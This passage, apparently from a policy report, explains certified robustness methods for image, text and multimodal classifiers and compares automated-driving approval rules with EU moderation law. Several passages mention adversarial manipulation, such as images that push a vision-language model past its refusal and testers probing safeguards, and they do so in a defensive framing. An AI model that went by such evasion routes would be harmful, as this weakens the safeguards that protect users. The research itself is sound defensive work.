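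The noise added to each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the majority label. An attacker changes the image by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The guarantee depends on how far this change can lower p.

A classifier could divide up the space of noisy images in endless ways, but a result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst one. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves. Only the noise in that direction matters then, and it follows an ordinary bell curve. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. Moving the image a distance r towards the boundary leaves the majority label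 with a probability of at least

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With two classes, the label keeps its majority while p′ is above 0.5. Because Φ(0) = 0.5, this holds as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, at least 75% of the noisy copies still get the original label. The guarantee ends at 0.64, though a real classifier may keep the original label beyond that distance because its boundary is unlikely to be the worst possible one.

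Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this guarantee is tight, meaning that p and σ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier labelled 49% of test images correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. They said that no other method of training provably robust models had worked on ImageNet.

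A radius of 0.64 is small. In a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes every value equally can change each by only 0.0016, less than half a step on a 255-step brightness scale. Stickers on a stop sign far exceed this limit, because changing just 100 pixels by 0.5 in all three colours gives a distance of 8.7.

The operator also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so uses a lower confidence bound. If all 100 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, so the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 0.75, however good the model is. With 10,000 copies that all get the same label, it could reach 1.60. More noise (a higher σ) also increases the radius, but only if the model can still recognise what is in the noisy image.

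### Hiding words instead of shifting them

Operators can't add numerical noise directly to a word. They could add it to the list of numbers that a language model converts each word into, but a radius in these numbers doesn't translate into a number of changed words. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, note that guarantees of this type typically don't cover even one inserted or deleted word.

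Smoothing works for images because two similar images produce overlapping sets of noisy copies. For text, an operator can create the overlap by hiding words. If two posts differ in only two words, they become identical whenever both words are hidden, and the model must then give them the same label. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2020 method that hid pixels in images and that other researchers applied to words a year later.

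The operator keeps k of the post's n words, chosen at random, replaces the rest with a blank marker, and repeats this many times. If an attacker has changed d words, the probability that a copy contains none of them is the number of ways to choose k words from the n − d unchanged ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Only the remaining copies can get a different label, so the vote changes by at most

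Δ = 1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

With two classes, the label is safe if p − Δ is above 0.5. For a post of 20 words, with 4 kept and p = 0.9, the results are:

| Words changed | Copies in which all of them are hidden | Δ | Guaranteed share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The guarantee covers any two changed words but not three. A better model would not help, because Δ for three words is above 0.5, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough. The operator could extend the guarantee to four changed words by keeping only two words per copy, if p stayed at 0.9. But p would probably fall, since few people could tell from two random words whether a post is hateful.

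### Synonyms, deletions and filtered copies

One way to get a guarantee for longer texts is to restrict which changes it covers. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word a list of permitted substitutes with similar meanings. An attacker may replace every word, but only with words from its list. If each of 20 words has five substitutes, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible texts, far too many to test. The researchers instead calculated ranges through the network, much as α,β-CROWN does. This method doesn't require thousands of copies, but it needs access to the model's parameters. The guarantee also doesn't cover an inserted word or a misspelling that isn't on the list.

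AdaptDel instead covers any inserted, deleted or replaced word. It makes each copy by deleting words at random, without leaving markers. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, one inserted word disappears from 90% of the copies, which then match copies of the original text. After d insertions, the original label's share of the vote therefore falls from p to no less than p × 0.9ᵈ. For d replacements, the lower limit is p − (1 − 0.9ᵈ). With p = 0.9 and two classes, the label is guaranteed to stay the same for up to five insertions or four replacements.

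Deleting 90% of the words harms a long text less than a short one. A 230-word film review keeps 23 words on average, which may be enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. Huang and colleagues therefore raise the deletion rate with the length of the text. Average accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.5% without smoothing to 88.0% with it, and the guarantee covered 2.9 edits on average. On spam emails, accuracy barely changed and the guarantee covered an average of 6.3 edits. On restaurant and shop reviews that the model had to rate from one to five stars, accuracy fell from 69% to 57%, and the guarantee covered only one edit on average. Spam probably contains many suspicious words, any of which is enough to identify it, while the difference between three and four stars may depend on a single word.

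Posts on social media are often short, which is a serious problem for this method. A typical HateCheck case is about nine words long, and at a deletion rate of 90%, 39% of the copies of a nine-word post would be empty. A lower rate would leave more words but reduce the number of edits covered. When Huang and colleagues set the minimum rate at 50% for film reviews, the guarantee covered an average of only 0.3 edits.

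Huang and colleagues also count the texts that a guarantee covers, and report increases of up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. These increases are less useful than they sound, because the count includes texts made by replacing a word with any other word in the vocabulary, so most of the texts counted are nonsense.

CluCERT tries to make the copies more natural. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program then replaces some words with similar ones, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. On average, the guarantee covered 1.6 replaced words for sentences from film reviews, 3.5 for news articles and 1.2 for mathematics problems, compared with 1.2, 2.8 and 0.8 for plain masking.

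There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. The guarantee applies to the shortened text, so an attacker who changes the original could also change which words the language model keeps. The proof counts votes from all copies, but the program discards some copies, and a change to the text could alter which ones it discards. The proof also assumes that two texts give identical copies once the changed words are hidden, but the copies may still differ if the program fills the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words. CluCERT may well make models more robust in practice, but its guaranteed limits are less secure than those of plain masking or deletion.

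### Guarantees for text and images together

A model that accepts both text and images can refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request arrives with a manipulated image. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, added noise to the image, collected an answer for each noisy copy, and had another language model judge whether each answer was harmful. This reduces the problem to two classes, so the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) applies. The resulting guarantee covers only changes to the image. The researchers describe adding noise to prompts as an open problem because text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise.

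The judge can make mistakes. If it is wrong with the same probability ε on harmful and harmless answers, and calls a share q of the answers harmless, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If a judge makes both kinds of error equally often, p is at least as large as q whenever q is above 0.5, so ignoring the errors is safe. But judges may make one kind more often than the other. If a judge missed 30% of harmful answers and never misjudged a harmless one, a 60% vote for "harmless" would mean that only 43% of the answers were harmless, and the guarantee would be false.

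Certification with 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds per request on four graphics processors. With 100 copies it took 2.8 seconds and gave about half the radius that 10,000 copies would, close to the ratio of the upper limits calculated earlier (0.75 and 1.60). For one request, the model gave mostly harmful answers on the noisy images, so certification could not guarantee a safe answer.

An attacker may also change the text. Separate guarantees for the text and the image are then not enough, because two changes that are each harmless alone can together make the label lose its majority. In the masking example, changing two words could reduce the vote from 0.90 to 0.53, and so could moving an image by 0.6. Both changes together could reduce it to well below half.

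Delattre, Wu and colleagues derived a guarantee that covers changes to text and images together in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026). They randomly replaced tokens (words or parts of words) and added noise to the image in the same copy, then calculated the worst combination of the two changes. They tested this on hateful memes in which the picture and the caption are each harmless alone. The table shows how text smoothing affected their safety classifier's accuracy without image noise. Accuracy starts at 100% because they used only memes that the unsmoothed classifier had flagged.

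| Share of tokens replaced | Replacement anywhere in the text | Replacement only in the appended part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 25% | 32.4% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 88.8% |

Replacing a quarter of the tokens throughout the text made the classifier miss two-thirds of the memes. Image noise alone lowered performance by only about 5 to 11 percentage points. If smoothing changes only the end of the text, the caption stays intact and accuracy remains high, but the guarantee covers only attacks that add to the end of the text.

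The classifier's threshold also has a large effect on the radius. Delattre and colleagues flag a meme if the probability of an "unsafe" label on a noisy copy is above 0.000046, rather than 0.5. With a threshold τ, the image radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the lower threshold raises the radius from 0.64 to 2.60 without any improvement in the model. It may also cause more false positives, since one "unsafe" vote in 10,000 exceeds the threshold. The tests on hateful memes could not measure false positives because all of the memes were unsafe.

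| Method | Changes covered | Average limit | Accuracy with smoothing (without) | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptDel, film reviews | Any inserted, deleted or replaced words | 2.9 words | 88.0% (93.5%) | 2.9 seconds |
| AdaptDel, spam | The same | 6.3 words | 97.7% (98.0%) | 4.1 seconds |
| CluCERT, film review sentences | Replaced words in a shortened text | 1.6 words | 91.0%, with a different model | About a seventh of an earlier method's |
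| Vision-language smoothing | Changes to the image only | Similar to image classifiers | Not comparable | 2.8 seconds for 100 copies |
| Hybrid smoothing | Appended tokens and changes to the image | 3.1 tokens | 91.0% (100%) | About 500 seconds |

The rows come from different tasks and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The hybrid smoothing limit is an average over 100 memes for which at least one of the compared methods could give a guarantee. A faster version took about 44 seconds but gave smaller limits.

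Tonneau and colleagues' figures imply about 51 million English tweets a day. Even at three seconds each, AdaptDel would need about 1,800 graphics processors running around the clock. Short tweets should take less time than film reviews, and a platform could smooth only the posts that score near its threshold. But the guarantee would then not cover the rest, including hateful posts disguised well enough to score far below the threshold.

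### Edits and meaning

A more basic objection is that these guarantees are defined by the number of edits, while moderation depends on meaning. Suppose a classifier correctly accepts "Women belong in parliament" and is guaranteed to make the same decision after any one-word insertion. It must then also accept "Women don't belong in parliament". If the platform's rules prohibit the second post, the guarantee proves that the classifier makes a mistake.

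With images, the right label is almost always the same throughout the guaranteed region, but with text, even a one-word change can produce a post that needs a different label. Inserting one word turns the first post about parliament into the second, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have a guarantee for the first that covers one-word insertions. A classifier that gets more pairs like this right will therefore have fewer guarantees.

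The results for hateful memes fit this explanation. When attackers could replace any token, the hybrid guarantee covered an average of only 0.33 tokens, compared with 3.07 when they could only append tokens. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the unsafe prompts themselves, because changing one or two tokens often switches the decision. Some of those switches are probably correct, because a different word can make a hateful caption harmless.

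The limit is also too narrow, because it can exclude posts that mean nearly the same thing. "Politics should be left to men" expresses much the same prejudice as the second post about parliament but shares no words with it. Turning one post into the other takes six edits. The only average limit in the table above six is the one for spam emails, which are far longer than these posts. A user can also evade the guarantee by disguising more words than it covers, although a guarantee for even one replaced word would cover a single misspelled slur.

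Defenders of these guarantees can reply that a proof needs a precisely defined set of changes. A program can count edits, but nobody has defined "same meaning" in a way that a program can check reliably. Huang and colleagues concede that edit distance is only a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning, but argue that it suits text better than the distances used for images. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't show that a platform should want the label to stay the same after every edit within the limit.

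Synonym lists are an attempt to define the set by meaning. They avoid the most obvious problem because they exclude "not". But similar words can differ in the respect that matters to a moderation rule. If a list treated a slur and the neutral name for the same group as synonyms, the classifier would have to give them the same label. Whether two words are interchangeable also depends on context. In CluCERT's opening example, an airline's response to delays changes from "thoughtful" to "polite", and a language model no longer classifies the sentence as positive. CluCERT presents this as an error, but in this context "polite" may be faint praise that amounts to a complaint.

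Limiting the guarantee to appended text suits some uses better than others. If someone asks for instructions for robbing a bank and adds a string of gibberish, the request is still harmful, so the label should stay the same. The guarantee also only needs to stop an attacker from turning "unsafe" into "safe", not the reverse. The limit is less convincing for hate speech, because a few words at the end can turn abuse into a quotation. Adding "he told me" to an insult takes three words, about as many as the hybrid guarantee covers on average.

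Smoothing can also help against attacks outside the guaranteed limit. Huang and colleagues attacked several models with TextFooler, which replaces important words with similar ones and can change more words than the guarantee covers. On film reviews, AdaptDel's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 48.5%, while that of a model trained on adversarial examples fell from 94.0% to 10.0%. They tested only 200 reviews, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. This is a good reason to use smoothing as a defence, though like any other attack test it provides experimental evidence, not a proof.

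But this extra robustness may come from ignoring words that matter. In the masking example, each copy has a 20% chance of keeping any given word, so "not" is missing from 80% of the copies. Only about 3% contain both "not" and the verb it negates, so most of the votes come from copies missing at least one of the two. Delattre and colleagues saw a similar effect with a method that hides parts of both the caption and the picture. When it kept half of each, the average probability of an "unsafe" label fell from 1 to 0.12, and the method could not provide a guarantee for any of the 100 memes.

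A platform that wanted a guarantee could restrict it to changes that nearly always preserve the label, such as misspellings, and use functional tests to check negation and quotation. It would have to run those tests on the smoothed classifier, because a model that handles HateCheck's negated sentences well on full text may fail them when most of the copies it votes on are missing the "not".

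## Official approval of automated driving and audits of content moderation

Carmakers in Europe and Japan need official approval before they can sell a car that drives itself. Platforms in the EU can use moderation software without approval, and no official has to accept evidence of its robustness first, such as a proof that a classifier's label stays the same when two words are changed. The largest platforms do have to publish error rates and pay for yearly audits.

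### UN Regulation 157 and its measurable limits

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside Europe, issued the first international rules for approving a car that takes over the driving. Regulation 157, which contains these rules, covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, brake and accelerate without further input once the driver has switched them on. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

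UNECE's original *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation therefore sets much of the operational design domain, whereas Uber wrote its own for the test car in Tempe.

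Several of the original requirements are numbers that an outsider can check. The sensors must detect other road users at least 46 metres ahead. A car at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second, so if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 16.7²/(2 × 5), or about 28 metres, to stop. That leaves 18 metres, or 1.1 seconds, for the software to react. At 130 km/h the braking distance alone is about 130 metres, so a sensor range that is adequate at 60 km/h can be far too short. The amended version makes the highest permitted speed depend on how well the sensors work in the current conditions.

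The car must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, even though pedestrians are banned from these roads. This requirement applies at every speed at which the system may operate. Uber's software had no such requirement for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

To get approval, a carmaker gives the authority documents on the system's design and supplies a representative car to a technical service, an organisation that carries out approval tests. The technical service inspects the carmaker's safety reasoning and tests the car on a track. The amended regulation adds tests on public roads. If the car meets the requirements, the authority must approve it. Other countries that apply the regulation receive notice of any approval, refusal or withdrawal.

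The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available by looking for signs such as blinking or head movements. If it finds fewer than two signs, it must warn the driver immediately and ask her to take over within 15 seconds. A driver watching television on a phone might still pass this check, since she blinks and moves her head. But the regulation doesn't rely on her to notice hazards, because the system has to handle emergencies itself and bring the car to a safe state if she doesn't respond.

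### The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 157 is precise mostly because its subject is narrow. Nobody could write a table of distances for every situation that a driverless taxi meets in a city, and UNECE's newer rules mostly don't set such distances. They cover any system that does all of the driving within its operational design domain, including motorway systems that sometimes return control to the driver and cars that have no driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

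Governments adopted these rules on 24 June 2026 in two votes, one under each of two treaties with overlapping membership. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a car approved in one country under the 1958 treaty can be sold in the other member countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 treaty, under which countries do not recognise each other's approvals and each decides whether to put the rules into its own law.

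The binding version, numbered 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 treaty six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it would take effect about a month after the vote, but the six-month objection period rules that out. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March.

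The new rules ask the maker for several kinds of evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes them from the draft of the version for the 1998 treaty, which has the same technical basis:

- The maker needs a safety management system, meaning a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development until the last car leaves service. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
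- The maker has to describe the operational design domain, including road types, weather, lighting and other road users.
- A safety case has to show, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- The maker tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and has to show that the simulation is credible. The authority can demand demonstrations or further tests.
- After launch, the maker monitors the cars, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authority. Each car also stores data about how the system performed.

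Including other road users in the description would have mattered in Tempe, where Uber's description of its domain left out how people behave. Who counts as a road user is still open to argument. At a meeting in May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that animals should count, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, which reproduces the meeting reports, notes that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian behaviours.

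To pass, the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than the one in Waymo's crash statistics, where the human drivers used for comparison include drunk and distracted ones. A competent and careful driver stops for a school bus even if other drivers don't, as in Austin.

The rules set no numerical threshold for this standard. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each maker can choose how to apply the standard and should explain its choice. One maker might compare crash rates, while another might simulate how quickly an attentive driver would react in each scenario. Neither approach is presumed better, so two approved cars may have passed quite different tests.

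This flexibility is reasonable, because few makers could drive the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's test requires before launch. But it makes the value of an approval depend heavily on how well the authority can criticise a safety case. Under mutual recognition, a weak review in one country also lets the car onto roads in the others. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the rules, told AFP that they are "not a compromise on safety". Nobody can check that claim until authorities have approved some cars and published how those cars performed.

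It is also uncertain whether the rules would have caught Waymo's school bus fault. The taxis broke traffic law, which the rules forbid, but a software update introduced the fault long after launch. An authority would have caught it beforehand only if it had re-examined that update with school buses in the tests. Mandatory reporting might have worked better. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance sets thresholds for the events that makers must report. If these include serious traffic violations without a crash, the regulator would learn about them from the maker instead of from television.

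### Self-certification in the United States

No US official approves a car before it goes on sale; instead, the maker certifies that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The standards include test procedures, but NHTSA (2020) explains that these govern the agency's own compliance tests. A maker can use other methods to check that its car complies, but it bears the legal risk if the car later fails an NHTSA test.

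Self-certification works when a standard sets a measurable requirement, such as a stopping distance. No federal standard covers automated driving, so a maker has nothing to certify about how the software behaves in traffic. NHTSA relies instead on its power over defects. NHTSA (2016) explained how that power extends to automated safety technology, and the bulletin received 28 comments about such technology. Some commenters said guidance was no substitute for performance standards, and one suggested requiring makers to monitor their systems constantly because a defect might show no outward sign. The UN rules adopted ten years later include such a requirement.

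In December 2024, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles that could have moved the United States closer to the UN approach. Under the proposal, *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024), an independent assessor would have examined each participant's safety case. Auto Innovators (2025), the carmakers' association, asked who would qualify as an assessor, what evidence would be enough, and how the programme could fit with self-certification. It wanted the programme to lead to an objective standard against which makers could certify their own vehicles.

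That objection reflects a legal difficulty as well as an industry preference. Sidley points out that federal law requires the safety standards to be specific and objective. A safety case is neither, because someone has to judge whether the system is "free from unreasonable risk". The United States voted for the UN rules, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public whether the draft conflicted with US standards. But Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law.

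Defenders of the US system can argue that it let Waymo build a service that seems to cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, and that more people would have died if Waymo had needed to wait for approval. This is a serious argument, but NHTSA can act on a defect only after finding it, and the school bus cases show how long a defect can last when it doesn't appear in crash reports.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

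The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) regulates how platforms moderate content but doesn't require them to get approval. Article 15 requires platforms, except small ones, to report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must describe any automated tools they use, state the tools' purpose and safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

The article doesn't define either term, and the choice of definition can change the reported error rate greatly. For the same removals in spring 2020, YouTube could have reported an error rate of 1.4% (the share of removed videos that it reinstated) or 50% (the share of appeals that succeeded). Meta's precision figures come from rechecked samples and are more informative, but they leave out every violation that the software missed, so a platform could improve its precision by removing only the most obvious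 cases.

Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report every six months, give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language, and state how many people moderate in each language. A similar reporting requirement in Myanmar would have exposed Facebook's shortage of Burmese-speaking reviewers before the violence there.

Measuring accuracy by language doesn't take much work. If about 10% of removals are wrong, a platform needs to recheck 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9/0.02², or about 860 removals, to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. For all 24 official languages, that is about 21,000 rechecks, compared with the millions of posts Meta was removing each day in December 2024. However, the duty covers only official languages, so a platform can leave out Turkish, Arabic and Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak. An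 average for English would also hide the higher false positive rate that Sap and colleagues found for African American English.

Article 37 requires these large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must have no conflict of interest and gets access to the company's data and premises. It then gives a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion on whether the platform met its duties under the Act. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

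Article 15 requires a platform to publish an error rate, and the platform can comply whether that rate is 5% or 30%. An auditor can question how the platform calculated the figure, and could take its own sample of posts and have people label them again. But even a perfect audit of this duty would show only that the published figure is accurate. A positive opinion is therefore easy to misread as a good grade for the software, when it doesn't establish that the classifier is good enough.

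The Act addresses consequences in Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess each year how their services, including their moderation systems, might contribute to serious harms, and to reduce those risks. The harms include damage to free expression, so platforms must consider over-removal as well as missed abuse. These articles are the part of the Act most like a carmaker's safety management system, but they don't require a platform to argue that a particular classifier is safe for a particular use.

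Individual users also get some protection from Article 20, which forbids platforms from deciding moderation complaints solely by automated means. Infobae described a process at Meta in which AI handles both the original decision and the appeal. A platform could not lawfully handle complaints that way in the EU.

### Why Article 15 of the AI Act mostly does not apply

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand errors and faults, as well as attacks such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause a mistake.

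The article covers only what the Act calls high-risk systems, although it sounds as if it were written for moderation classifiers. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, border control and police identification of people by their faces, but not content moderation. Classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, so an employer's tool that scans staff messages to judge their behaviour may be high-risk even if a platform's comment filter using almost the same model is not.

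Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars either. They are regulated under vehicle law, and the Act requires the EU to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Of the three technologies in this report, the article applies directly only to face recognition, and only to some uses, which don't include unlocking a phone.

Even there, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's article on accuracy sets no minimum level, so "appropriate" will still need an interpretation for each kind of system after those dates.

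### What moderation lacks, and whether it should have it

| Element | Driving under the UN rules | Driving in the US | Moderation under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions of use | Operational design domain | No federal requirement | None for the classifier, but accuracy by official language |
| Pass mark | A competent and careful driver, with few numbers | None for automated driving | None |
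| Independent tester | Approval authority and technical service | NHTSA, after sale | An auditor, who checks compliance with the Act |
| Incident reports | Safety-relevant events | Crashes | Totals and error rates, not individual failures |
| Power to stop use | Withdrawal of approval | Recall | Fines, orders and, as a last resort, a temporary block on the service |

The lack of a pass mark for content moderation is the easiest omission to defend. To set a maximum error rate for hate speech, a government would need a reference set of correct answers, so it would be deciding which posts a private company should remove, including lawful ones. A limit only on missed violations would also encourage platforms to delete any doubtful post. The state already decides what counts as a crash or a red light when it regulates cars, and few people object.

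But the UN rules show that a regulator can ask for a standard without choosing the number. A platform could set a target for each of its rules, publish it with the reasons and say how it measures success. The state would then check whether the company had met its targets. A platform that wanted to allow harsh political insults could do so openly. Readers could see whose labels the platform had used, although this would not settle whose labels are right.

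Free expression is a much weaker reason for not having an independent test, because a tester can apply the platform's own policy, as the Oversight Board does, and count both the posts wrongly removed and the posts wrongly left up. Changes in policy are not a good reason either, since the tests can be repeated after each change, as they can when Waymo changes its software.

Content moderation also lacks incident reports. Reporting every mistaken removal would be pointless at Meta's scale, but missed death threats are rare enough to investigate one by one. In the case of the journalist whose picture a user marked with a bullseye, the public learned about the failed first review because the Oversight Board took up the case. Mandatory reports of such failures would show whether this one was isolated. The rules would have to strictly limit what the platform passes on, since the reports would contain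 users' posts and victims' names.

Requiring prior approval that regulators can withdraw seems wrong for content moderation. If a city takes a faulty self-driving taxi off the road, people can travel some other way. If a regulator switched off a faulty hate speech classifier, the hate speech would stay up because human reviewers could not read everything the software had been filtering. Approval would also give officials a veto over the tools used to moderate public speech, which a government might use against its critics. An order to fix a specific fault by a set date carries less of that risk.

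### Safety cases for systems that process language

No law requires a safety case for a moderation classifier, but researchers have sketched some for chatbots and other language models. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines an argument that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The developer identifies how the model might cause harm, chooses tasks that stand in for those harms, and shows that the model fails at the tasks. This argument no longer holds when models improve. It is also of little use for moderation, where the danger is that the software works badly.

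*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem more directly. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant has safeguards against harmful requests. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort this takes. The developer then uses this estimate in a model of how many people that much effort would deter. If someone finds an easier way past the safeguards after launch, the estimated risk goes up and the developer has to respond.

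Measuring the effort needed to evade moderation is also useful, since users can keep trying new ways to disguise their content. But the second half of the argument is weak, because it needs data on how determined users are, and a user who wants to insult a stranger may behave very differently from one who wants help with a weapon.

A safety case for moderation would be most convincing if the platform made a narrow claim, for example that a trained person sees and acts on any credible death threat within an hour of a report. The table compares the three steps of the argument for this claim with the threats against the journalist in 2025.

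| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The report reaches a person quickly | Waiting times for reported threats, by language | Meta reviewed neither threat promptly |
| The reviewer recognises the threat | Error rates on known threats mixed into the reviewers' work, including pictures | The first review left both threats up |
| The platform acts in time | Time from report to removal | Meta acted only after a second review |

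A classifier's accuracy would support at most part of the first step, much as the detection rate did for Uber's car. The platform would also need a second claim, about how rarely it mistakes harmless posts for threats and removes them, because it could satisfy the first claim by deleting every reported post that contains the word "kill".
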